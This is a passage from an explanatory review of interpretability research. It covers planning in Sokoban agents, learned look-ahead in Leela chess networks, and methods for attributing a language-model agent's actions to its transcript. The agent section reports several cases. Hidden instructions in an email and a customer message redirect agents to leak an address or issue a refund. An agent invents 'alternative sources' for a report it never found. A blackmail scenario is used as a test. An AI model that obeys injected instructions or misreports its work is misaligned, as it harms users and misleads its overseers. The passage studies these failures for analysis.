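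To check this explanation, the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive. The network then kept the dead end and planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on similar cases from 512 levels. The change kept the neighbouring arrow in place 85.1% of the time for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term channels. The researchers point out that negative values in the short-term channels also have other uses.

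One of these is choosing between competing routes. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, so a small advantage for one grows quickly until the others are inactive. In a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target, both appeared on the first pass, and one disappeared within about two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions' channels, both routes remained.

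### A level sixteen times the size

A good account of a mechanism should predict how it fails and how to repair it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, on larger versions of the level with the dead end. The network's final layers accept only 10 × 10 boards, so they used a small replacement that reads the next action from the top layer's hidden state. The agent solved the level at 20 × 20 but failed at 30 × 30 and 40 × 40. It failed because the values in the path channels faded as a route grew, and the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

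The researchers therefore multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by a constant, without retraining, and the agent solved the 40 × 40 level. The main text gives the constant as 1.4, but according to the appendix, 1.2 solved the level, while at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and the values elsewhere became chaotic. A factor of 1.2 also let the agent solve zigzag mazes up to 25 × 25, when it had previously failed at 16 × 16.

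This supports the diagnosis that the plan had been fading. It is weaker evidence for the exact role of the route-extending kernels, because the researchers scaled all the weights that carry the hidden state forward. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well.

### Is it planning?

The agent forms sequences of future moves, and the edits show that it acts on them. Planning also requires evaluating the consequences of those moves, and researchers disagree about whether the agent does this.

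Bush and colleagues argue that the agent evaluates its plans. In their examples, it drops a short route that would trap it and chooses a longer one, or it first sends two boxes to the same target and then redirects one. It also plans routes for boxes in levels where the researchers have removed the agent from the board. However, these are selected examples from handmade levels. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which their agent is less flexible and keeps trying indefinitely to put two boxes onto the same target.

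The same 2024 paper concludes, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the usual sense of generating several plans, predicting the value of each and choosing the best. The researchers looked for a separate value for each plan and did not find one. They also found little relation between the number of thinking steps a level needed and the amount of work the standard search algorithm A* needed to solve it.

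In an experiment in the 2025 paper, the researchers gave a box two partly finished routes to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and left two squares to fill in on each. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so the agent should prefer the short route. The network chose the long one because that route reached the target with stronger values. When the long route had three squares left and the short one still had two, the network chose the short one. The agent normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner, and it doesn't seem to compare the routes' lengths or step penalties.

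So the network evaluates consequences in a limited way. Its kernels represent where a box will land, its negative values rule out impossible pushes, and a route that connects a box to a target beats one that doesn't. This counts as planning if "evaluate" is read fairly generously, but the evidence so far is against it if evaluating requires comparing predicted outcomes. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the values in the path channels as similar to a value function, and they call the agent a "mesa-optimizer", a trained network that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. That label depends on the generous reading, because the values don't reflect the length of a route even though the reward does.

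The account is also incomplete. It covers single routes well, but Sokoban is hard largely because boxes interfere with each other, and the researchers can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch boxes. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Twenty-one channels have no label. They may not matter much, since erasing the memory of all 37 non-path channels reduced performance by only 10.5%, but the researchers report no separate test of the 21. Even the labelled channels do more than their labels suggest. A simple model based on what is on the board and where the boxes and agent will go predicted the box channels' values with a correlation of 66.4%, which the researchers consider a lower bound because the model was simple.

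They found path channels and similar kernels in four more agents they trained from different random starting weights, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run. But all five agents share a design that suits the game unusually well, with a hidden state laid out like the board and kernels that connect neighbouring squares. Language models and robot controllers don't have this layout. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, which is also a grid world. Both groups also found decodable plans in Sokoban networks without memory, which have to compute everything within a single frame.

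### Why Bush and colleagues left attribution out

Bush and colleagues decided against using attribution because it can depend on subjective interpretation, citing the Breakout and Amidar experiments by Atrey and colleagues. The same objection applies to part of their own evidence, since someone has to look at the decoded arrows and judge that the agent has "realised" a route is blocked. The later work on kernels is valuable partly because it replaces some of these judgements with tests, such as the one in which the plan went through a wall.

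A stronger reason to avoid attribution here is that explaining only the next action can miss parts of the plan that affect later moves. Suppose a researcher adds a wall to each empty square in turn and measures how much the agent's next action changes. This would be a sensible perturbation map, made from boards that could really occur, and it might pick out the route of the box that the agent is about to push. But suppose the agent also plans to push another box forty moves later. If a wall on that box's route left the next action unchanged, the square would score zero, even though the wall would force a new plan.

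Bush and colleagues added walls during play and watched the agent's plan instead of its next action. In all five examples, the arrows showing the plan shifted to a new route over the following steps. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in three of five examples.

Attribution can still be useful if the output being explained is part of the plan instead of the action. To explain why routes stop at targets, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much the frame and other channels each contributed to a "box right" channel. The route-extending kernels alone would have carried the arrows too far, onto the target itself, but negative contributions from the frame and the target channels cancelled the excess. This attribution works on a single planned push, but the researchers first had to find the channel that represented it.

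## Look-ahead inside a chess network that sees one position

The Sokoban agent solved more levels when it had extra time to work on the plan in its memory. The policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero has no memory or extra time. It passes one position through its layers once and outputs a probability for each legal move. An attribution method can therefore score the network's entire input, so chess should suit attribution well. It is still unclear whether attribution can reveal a computation about future moves.

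### Scoring the pieces on the board

SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), one of the methods in Huber and colleagues' Atari benchmark, had its main test in chess. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, remove one piece at a time, never a king, and ask the chess program for new Q-values. A softmax turns these into relative preferences, and the fall in preference for the chosen move â is

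Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), where P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Here s is the position and s′ is the same position without the piece. A high Δp means the piece matters specifically to the chosen move. As in the Atari benchmark, the score combines Δp with a relevance term, K, which falls below 1 when the relative preferences among the other moves shift. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it stays low if either is low.

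Suppose a position has three legal moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and the program plays the first. Removing three different pieces might have these effects:

| Piece removed | New Q-values | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | −1, −2, −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Losing the queen makes every move worse by the same amount, so the queen scores 0, although a method that measures any change in value would mark it as very important. Losing the knight hurts only the chosen move. Losing the pawn leaves the chosen move as good as before but makes another move attractive. In this example, SARFA's relevance term lowers the irrelevant pawn's score from 0.59 to 0.48, which doesn't remove it from the map.

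To test the maps, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles, and used the majority view. SARFA's scores separated marked from unmarked pieces with an area under the curve of 0.92, so a marked piece would outscore an unmarked one about 92% of the time. The figure stayed at 0.92 when the researchers first deleted a random unmarked piece.

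They also gave 15 puzzles to 40 club-level players. The players solved 72% with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, 41% with maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method and 25% with object saliency maps. Evidently, a map that highlights the wrong pieces can make players do worse than they would with no map. However, the paper's text describes the object saliency maps as marginally better than none, which contradicts these figures.

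These are good results for attribution, but a map that agrees with experts may not match how the program chose its move. Most of the maps explain Stockfish, a program that searches future positions using a procedure its programmers wrote. We therefore know that look-ahead produced its moves, and can check how much of that look-ahead a map shows.

In one position, Stockfish gives up its queen by capturing on h7. The enemy king has to recapture, and a rook then checkmates it from h5 while a bishop guards its escape square. SARFA highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop. A good player can work out the rest from these three pieces, but the map doesn't show the order of the moves or the square h5. SARFA scores pieces by removing them, so it can't score an empty square like h5. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) uses Shapley values instead of scoring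 each piece separately, which should help when two pieces do the same job. But it also works by removing pieces, so it can't score empty squares either.

### A strong player without a search

In competition, Leela combines its network with a programmed search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone to test whether it had learned to look ahead. A bot that plays directly from a Leela network's move probabilities has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, well beyond most amateurs. The network they studied originally received the last eight positions, so they retrained it slightly to work from one.

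Leela's strong play doesn't prove that it looks ahead. The network learned from the results of searches by an earlier version, so it could have learned to recognise positions where a search recommends a sacrifice without representing any of the moves that follow.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares. For every pair of squares, each head computes a weight that sets how much to copy. A move's final score depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves in the lists for the squares they involve.

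They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's next turn. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6 with check, Black's only legal reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

The researchers wanted positions that a player would find hard to judge at a glance. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions were at least three moves long, and used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters as a filter. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met these conditions:

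- The weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of no more than 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

Activation patching also needs a second, slightly different position for each puzzle. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but barely lowered the weak network's, then chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. This would probably rule out a new pawn that attacks g6, for instance, because it spoils the knight sacrifice for a reason obvious enough to affect the weak network too. Leela's greater sensitivity to the chosen changes could come from look-ahead, but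 it could also come from having learned more patterns, so the case for look-ahead depends on where in the network the change has its effect.

### From the altered square to the third move

Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on the original position and replaced the numbers for one square, after one layer, with those from the altered position. They measured the fall in the log-odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)). The important squares changed with depth:

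| Part of the network | Square that stands out | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | The altered square | h6 |
| Middle layers | Target of the third move | h4 |
| Late layers | Target of the first move | g6 |

At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares outside these three categories averaged 0.55.

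The first and last stages are unsurprising, because the two inputs differ at the altered square and the first move's target feeds directly into the score of the correct move. The middle stage is the evidence for look-ahead. In the example, h4 is empty in both positions, so the network receives the same input there. The network must have computed any difference in the numbers for h4 at layer 10 using information from other squares.

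A map of the input can show the first stage, because changing what stands on h6 changes the output, but not the second, because the information that matters at h4 isn't in the input. Puri and colleagues suggest extending SARFA by adding pieces to empty squares. A white pawn on h4 would then get a high score if it spoiled the mate, but so would one on e4, f4 or g4, since each would block the rook's path. The map would show that the row has to be clear, but not whether the network represents the rook's arrival on h4 or has only learned the pattern.

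### Information that travels backward in time

When the researchers patched attention heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12) had by far the largest effect. It often copies information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the example). The importance shifts from one square to the other at roughly this layer.

Each head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, including a square with itself. Setting the single weight between the two target squares to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect. A drop of that size is striking for a change to one weight, but in most puzzles the drop was below 1.5.

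Other heads seem to work out what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could identify the squares it would attack from there. To test this, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's target square, except back to the square the piece came from. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

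Finally, they trained a probe to identify the third move's target from the activations, given the first move's target. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Such accuracy is possible because they chose puzzles whose solutions are nearly forced and which Leela solves completely. But the third move isn't obvious from the board, since the weak network gave it a probability of no more than 10% even when given the position just before it.

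The probe shows that the information is present, and the patching and the blocked weights show that Leela uses it. Together they are strong evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge, they don't explain the algorithm. Nobody can yet explain how Leela arrives at h4, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues can partly explain the algorithm of a network that plays Sokoban.

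In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The researchers didn't intend this pattern, which appears in 47% of the unfiltered set. The results were weaker for the other 17% of the filtered puzzles, where the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined.

### Further moves and second choices

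Cruz (2025, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*) followed up this difference by sorting puzzles by which moves share a target square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's target square and the third move landed elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three target squares differed, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in longer lines that did not. Leela may therefore have several look-ahead mechanisms for different kinds of position.

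Cruz reports that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' turns, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. Patching the fifth move's target square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. The effect for the seventh move was small, and a probe found its target square only slightly more often than a probe on a random network did. Cruz considers seven moves close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

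The results for the opponent's replies conflict. Probes could read the replies' target squares with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when no other move shared them. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse.

To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz searched four million puzzles for positions where the network's probability was split between two first moves, each with a clear continuation, and found 609. Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers alternatives. The result suggests that Leela represents both lines, but the rise could happen without the network comparing them, because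 the probabilities must add up to 1 and weakening one candidate strengthens the other.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the lines stay largely separate in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. The researchers trained simplified substitutes for the network's layers that break each layer's output into a small number of active features, many of which a chess player can label, such as "opponent's knight". They then listed the 100 features with the most influence on each of the two most probable moves in a position. On average, only 7% of all the features listed for a position were on both lists. The overlap was 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move and 8.4% when it was undecided.

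Lin and colleagues also traced a puzzle with the same knight move to g6 and rook mate on h4. While BT4 supported the knight move, features for a rook attack were active on h4, and later features carried that information to g6. This agrees with the earlier results, which came from a different network and method.

So the evidence for look-ahead is good, but there is less evidence that the network evaluates its candidate lines, as planning would require. If the lines barely interact, the choice between them may happen only at the end, when the softmax compares their scores. Cruz is more cautious and concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

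### Solutions that the last layers override

Leela's earlier layers sometimes favor the winning move even though the network ends up playing a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded move probabilities after every layer using the logit lens, which cancels the contributions of all later layers and passes the result to the network's output stage. Play based on these probabilities improves with depth, from a rating of about 600 after the first layer to 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the whole network.

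In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. With filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 that Leela solved. The table follows the probability of the winning move in two forgotten puzzles, with layers numbered from 0 to 14:

| Winning move | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output | Leela's choice |
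|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook sacrifice that wins material | 88% | 87% | 61% | 12% | A safe rook check, 40% |
| Queen sacrifice that forces mate | 43% | 62% | 54% | 29% | A losing queen capture, 64% |

To check whether the intermediate layers solve the forgotten puzzles by luck rather than by look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues ran Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. By their patching measure, look-ahead was present in 86% of the forgotten puzzles they could test. The third move's target was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Removing the special weight in L12H12 again lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

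They then took puzzles where look-ahead was present and the solution still ranked first just before the last layer. Removing the special weight moved the solution out of first place in 30% of these puzzles, compared with 10% when they removed the head's other 4,095 weights. When they also removed a similar weight in another head, the figure rose to 44%. These are minimum estimates of how often the intermediate solution needs look-ahead, because information could reach the first move's target by other routes. Simpler cues may be enough in some of the remaining puzzles.

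Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases Leela plays a quiet move instead. They also scored each layer's preferred moves using the hand-written evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish, and found that the late layers increasingly favoured king safety and fewer enemy threats.

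To test this explanation, they shifted the activations after layer 13 in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, as it gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. Shifts in random directions helped much less, which supports the explanation. But with the original shift, Leela also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift did more than recover solutions the network had already found. Most of the forgotten solutions are checks or captures, so any general shift towards attacking play would favour them.

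The training objective doesn't seem to be at fault. Leela is trained to match the results of a search, and on the forgotten puzzles that search put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move. Caution probably helps in the ordinary games that make up the training data, and the network also applies it in rare positions where caution is a mistake.

All three original tests for look-ahead thus come out positive in positions where Leela plays a different move. Finding a planning mechanism in a network does not show that the mechanism decided the move. Showing that requires disabling the mechanism in the same position and checking whether the move changes. A fall in log-odds isn't always enough, because a fall of 1.5 lowers a probability of 95% to 81%, and Leela would still play the same move.

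An attribution map would not help identify a forgotten puzzle. In the first example, a map for the chosen move would score the pieces that support the rook check. A map for the sacrifice would explain its final probability of 12% but not show that the probability was 88% four layers earlier.

### A pawn that hides a checkmate

Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in BT4, and in this case removing a piece exposed it. In one position, White can checkmate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 finds the right move in 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, but here it gives the mate a probability of only 28.8% and prefers a different move, a pawn capture, at 35.8%. When they removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mate rose to 91.7%.

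SARFA removes pieces in the same way, so attribution could have found this pawn. For the preferred pawn capture, Δp would be about 0.36. An attribution map would not explain why an unrelated pawn matters so much. Lin and colleagues propose that the pawn makes White's queen and king seem well defended, which favours cautious moves. Their evidence for the individual steps is thin. Suppressing the feature they link to the queen's protection raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points, while removing the pawn raised it by 63. Most of how the pawn affects the decision is still unexplained.

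The location of a mechanism can also depend on the input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as part of its input. Like Leela, it has a separate token for each square, and *Chessformer* (2026) describes how this lets researchers link an internal feature's activity to a particular square. Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered for a move. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen together, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 with the same position and weights moved this average 0.9 layers deeper in a network of only eight layers.

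Litman found no clear increase in the shift for longer mates. After he subtracted the shift for the network's best alternative move, 0.15 layers remained for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. Longer mates should show a larger shift if a higher rating makes the network look further ahead and this takes more layers. The type of move predicted the shift better than the length of the solution. These figures measure how depth changes with skill, so they don't rule out look-ahead in Maia-3. They do mean that a head which matters at one skill setting may matter much less at another, even in the same position.

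## Attributing a language-model agent's action to its history

A language-model agent reads a transcript that begins with its instructions, then writes some reasoning and an action, such as a web search or an email. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the transcript, which the model rereads before its next step. Much of the agent's memory is therefore visible as input. To test whether an event forty steps ago affected an action, a researcher can delete the event from the transcript or score it directly, without tracing gradients through a hidden state.

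### Revealing the transcript step by step

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, divide a transcript into components C₁, C₂ and so on. Each one is a single observation or action, such as a user's message, a thought, a tool result or a retrieved memory. They give the model longer and longer prefixes of the transcript and compute how probable it finds a, the action the agent eventually took:

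ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

The gain gᵢ is the score of component i. A large gain means that the action became much more likely when that component appeared.

The second stage scores the sentences inside the components with the largest gains. If P is the transcript up to and including such a component, each sentence s gets two scores:

Drop(s) = log p(a | P) − log p(a | P without s)

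Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | P)

Drop is high if the action depends on the sentence, and Hold is high if the sentence alone is nearly enough to produce the action. The final score is their sum. The log p(a | P) terms cancel, leaving log p(a | s) − log p(a | P without s), which compares how likely the action is given only the sentence with how likely it is given everything else in P.

Qian and colleagues tried this on eight transcripts from agents built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The same model computed the scores. In one transcript, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. In another, an email contains a hidden instruction to send the user's address to a stranger, and the method identified that instruction. In a third, the agent fails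 to find a report but writes a training manual about it anyway, claiming to have used "alternative sources". The method attributed the manual to the user's request, which had described the report's findings. Attribution is useful here because it contradicts the agent's own account.

For a numerical test, five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The table shows how often a method ranked at least one of these sentences in its top one, three or five. Leave-one-out removes one sentence at a time, and ContextCite removes many random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the results.

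| Method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop plus Hold | 93.75% | 100% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out | 81.25% | 93.75% | 100% |
| ContextCite | 81.25% | 93.75% | 93.75% |

All of these figures are multiples of one sixteenth, so the lead over leave-one-out probably comes from two items out of 16. The test also covers only the second stage, because the sentences came from components that the first stage had already selected. The annotators judged what seemed likely to have mattered, as the strong players did when they marked chess pieces for SARFA. A more direct check would delete the top sentence and rerun the agent, but Qian and colleagues report no such runs.

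### When either of two results is enough

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to postpone an outdoor event. It asks two weather services, A and B, and both forecast a storm. The probability of "postpone" is 1% before either forecast, 95% after one, and still 95% after both.

| Method | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gain, A first | 4.55 | 0 |
| Likelihood gain, B first | 0 | 4.55 |
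| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2.28 | 2.28 |

The first forecast gets all the credit (log 0.95 − log 0.01 = 4.55) and the second gets none. Swapping their order swaps the scores, although the agent has the same information and makes the same decision. The likelihood gain correctly identifies when the action became likely, but it doesn't show that the agent postponed the event because of A and not B, since the agent would have done the same without A. Leave-one-out gives neither forecast credit, as with redundant frames in a game. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, as it did for the dog's two ears.

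If an action needs two results together, such as an order number and a manager's approval, the likelihood gain has the opposite bias. The first result has no effect on its own, so the second gets all the credit.

The second stage handles redundancy better. If both forecasts were sentences in one component, each would score log 0.95 − log 0.95 = 0, ranking above an irrelevant sentence, which would score −4.55. But when the forecasts are separate components, the second forecast has no gain, so its sentences never reach this stage.

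Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, compared the likelihood gain with leave-one-out on 1,349 transcripts. Annotation by a language model, with human review, had marked one earlier component in each as the main cause of the agent's action. The table shows how often each method ranked that component first:

| What the agent did | Likelihood gain | Leave-one-out |
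|---|---|---|
| Carried out the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Took an unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refused an unsafe request | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All transcripts | 36.9% | 53.7% |

The likelihood gain did better only when the agent carried out the user's task. In those cases, the main cause is often the user's original request, which comes early in the transcript. Later steps may repeat enough of the request that removing it has little effect, which would favour a score that credits whatever comes first. The benchmark can't show which method is more faithful to the agent, because its labels are judgements about transcripts and allow only one main cause.

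Sometimes the right source for an action depends on the question being asked about it. In an example from *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026), an agent cancels a flight reservation. A policy and the user's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the user's first request explains where it got the reservation number. One score for the whole action mixes these two explanations together.

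Their method therefore takes a question as an extra input. It compares the real action with an alternative that leaves out the aspect the question is about. It then uses gradients to score words by their effect on this choice, giving more weight to words related to the question. It computes the scores with small models instead of the agent's own. On 1,041 questions about agents that ran on GPT-4.1, the method ranked the labelled source first for 38% to 57% of questions, depending on the small model.

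With the same three models, the likelihood gain ranked the source first only 26%, 7% and 0.1% of the time. In the worst case, the source was still among the top three 42% of the time, so some other step must regularly have ranked first. The likelihood gain may work better with the agent's own model, which Qian and colleagues used.

### Credit for the agent's own notes

In another of the eight transcripts, a user tells a delivery agent about a sudden rainstorm. The agent records heavy rain and high risk in its memory, then moves the delivery from the front door to the garage. The largest gain came from this memory update rather than the user's report. Similarly, when a fitness coach recommended gentle exercise, the largest gain came from the coach's earlier reply about a knee injury rather than the user's message reporting the injury.

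These scores may be correct, but they credit text that the agent wrote because of something else. Suppose the probability that the agent moves a parcel is 2% before the user's report, 5% after it and 95% after the agent's note about it. The probability can stay low until the note appears because the method measures the probability of the final action immediately after each prefix, whereas the model would normally write the note first. Suppose also that the note alone is enough for the action, and that the agent always writes the note after the report and never otherwise.

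| Change | Effect for the report | Effect for the note |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to the prefix (likelihood gain) | 0.92 | 2.94 |
| Delete it, keep the rest of the transcript | 0 | 2.94 |
| Delete it, let the agent continue from there | 3.86 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the note gets most or all of the credit. In the third, the report gets all of it. Without the report, the agent never writes the note, and if a researcher deletes only the note, the agent writes it again. As with the lamp and the key, the credit depends on whether the future is recorded or re-run.

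The results of Chen and colleagues are consistent with this problem. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out ranked the main cause first 85% of the time when it came immediately before the action, but 37% of the time when other components came between them. Some transcripts also had labels for further steps that spread an attacker's influence or carried out the unsafe action. Across the benchmark's three sources, leave-one-out ranked 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out the action in its top three, but 21% to 29% of the steps that spread the influence.

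Text can pass on an influence without mentioning it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of that reasoning and sampled 100 continuations.

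The more of the old reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Some of the increase would probably occur with any reasoning that ended in the same answer, so a useful control would be unhinted reasoning that made the same mistake. But the experiment shows that text can keep influencing a model after the text's original cause has been removed. An attribution method applied to the hint-free version could attribute the answer only to the question and the reasoning.

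The labeled source of a false claim also affects how often a model corrects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an experiment that moved identical false claims from a model's own thoughts to messages from a user, tool or memory. After the move, the rate of explicit correction rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. An agent's own notes may therefore be especially likely to pass on a mistake.

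### Letting the model continue

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's importance by replacing it and letting the model regenerate everything after it. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, with an average of 144 sentences. At each sentence S, they generated 100 continuations that kept S and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence T in its place. They then compared the final answers:

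importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The condition on T excludes cases where the model writes the same thought again.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. In sentence 13, it switches to a plan to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually leads to the correct answer, 19. When the researchers let the model continue from each sentence, its accuracy rises sharply at sentence 13. If they instead force it to answer immediately after that sentence, it gets the answer wrong because it has not yet done the calculation.

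Across the 20 solutions, the forced-answer test gave the most importance to calculations, while regeneration gave more to plans and to doubts about earlier steps. Like the forced-answer test, the likelihood gain scores the final action before the agent has written the steps in between, so it probably undervalues plans too.

Regeneration has trouble with redundancy too. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully deal with steps that have several sufficient causes. If regeneration removes a thought but the model produces it again three sentences later, the thought seems unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore keep regenerating until the thought no longer returns, and count how many attempts this takes. They then calculate importance only from continuations in which it never returns. This can introduce bias, because those may be the continuations in which the model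 has already changed course for another reason.

They also found that handwritten replacements are a poor substitute for regenerated ones. In a scenario where models sometimes commit blackmail, they inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the surrounding text 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had generated at that point. The handwritten ones also changed the rate of blackmail much less. An edit may therefore seem to have no effect because the model ignores it.

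With agents, regeneration can also make irrelevant early steps look important. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) redraws one step of a failed run, lets the agent continue and measures how often it still fails. Suppose a run fails only if step 2 goes wrong, which happens 40% of the time. Redrawing step 2 reduces the failure rate from 100% to 40%. Redrawing step 1 has the same effect even if step 1 is irrelevant, because the agent then redoes step 2 as well. Redrawing step 3 changes nothing. Shah therefore blames the latest step with a statistically clear effect, here step 2.

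This rule finds the agent's last chance to avoid the failure, which may not be where the problem began. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and the rule attributes the failure to the agent's decision to obey that instruction. Measuring the message's own effect requires editing the message, which the software also allows. For failures that occur only when two mistakes combine, Shah uses Shapley values. In a synthetic test with known causes, the two responsible steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant one scored about 0. Shah tested the method only on synthetic cases like this.

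An agent also changes things outside its transcript. If it deleted a file at step 10, removing step 10 from the transcript does not bring the file back. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that editing the transcript without changing the environment measures only the effect of what the agent reads. To measure the full effect of a mistake, the researcher has to restore the environment to its state before the mistake, which can be difficult to do exactly.

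Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, restored each state five times and continued each copy with a fixed program instead of a language model. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The final result of the task was the same throughout, so the errors may sometimes be harmless. However, none of the work they reviewed on re-running language-model agents reports how well its restored runs match the originals.

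### Which step caused the failure?

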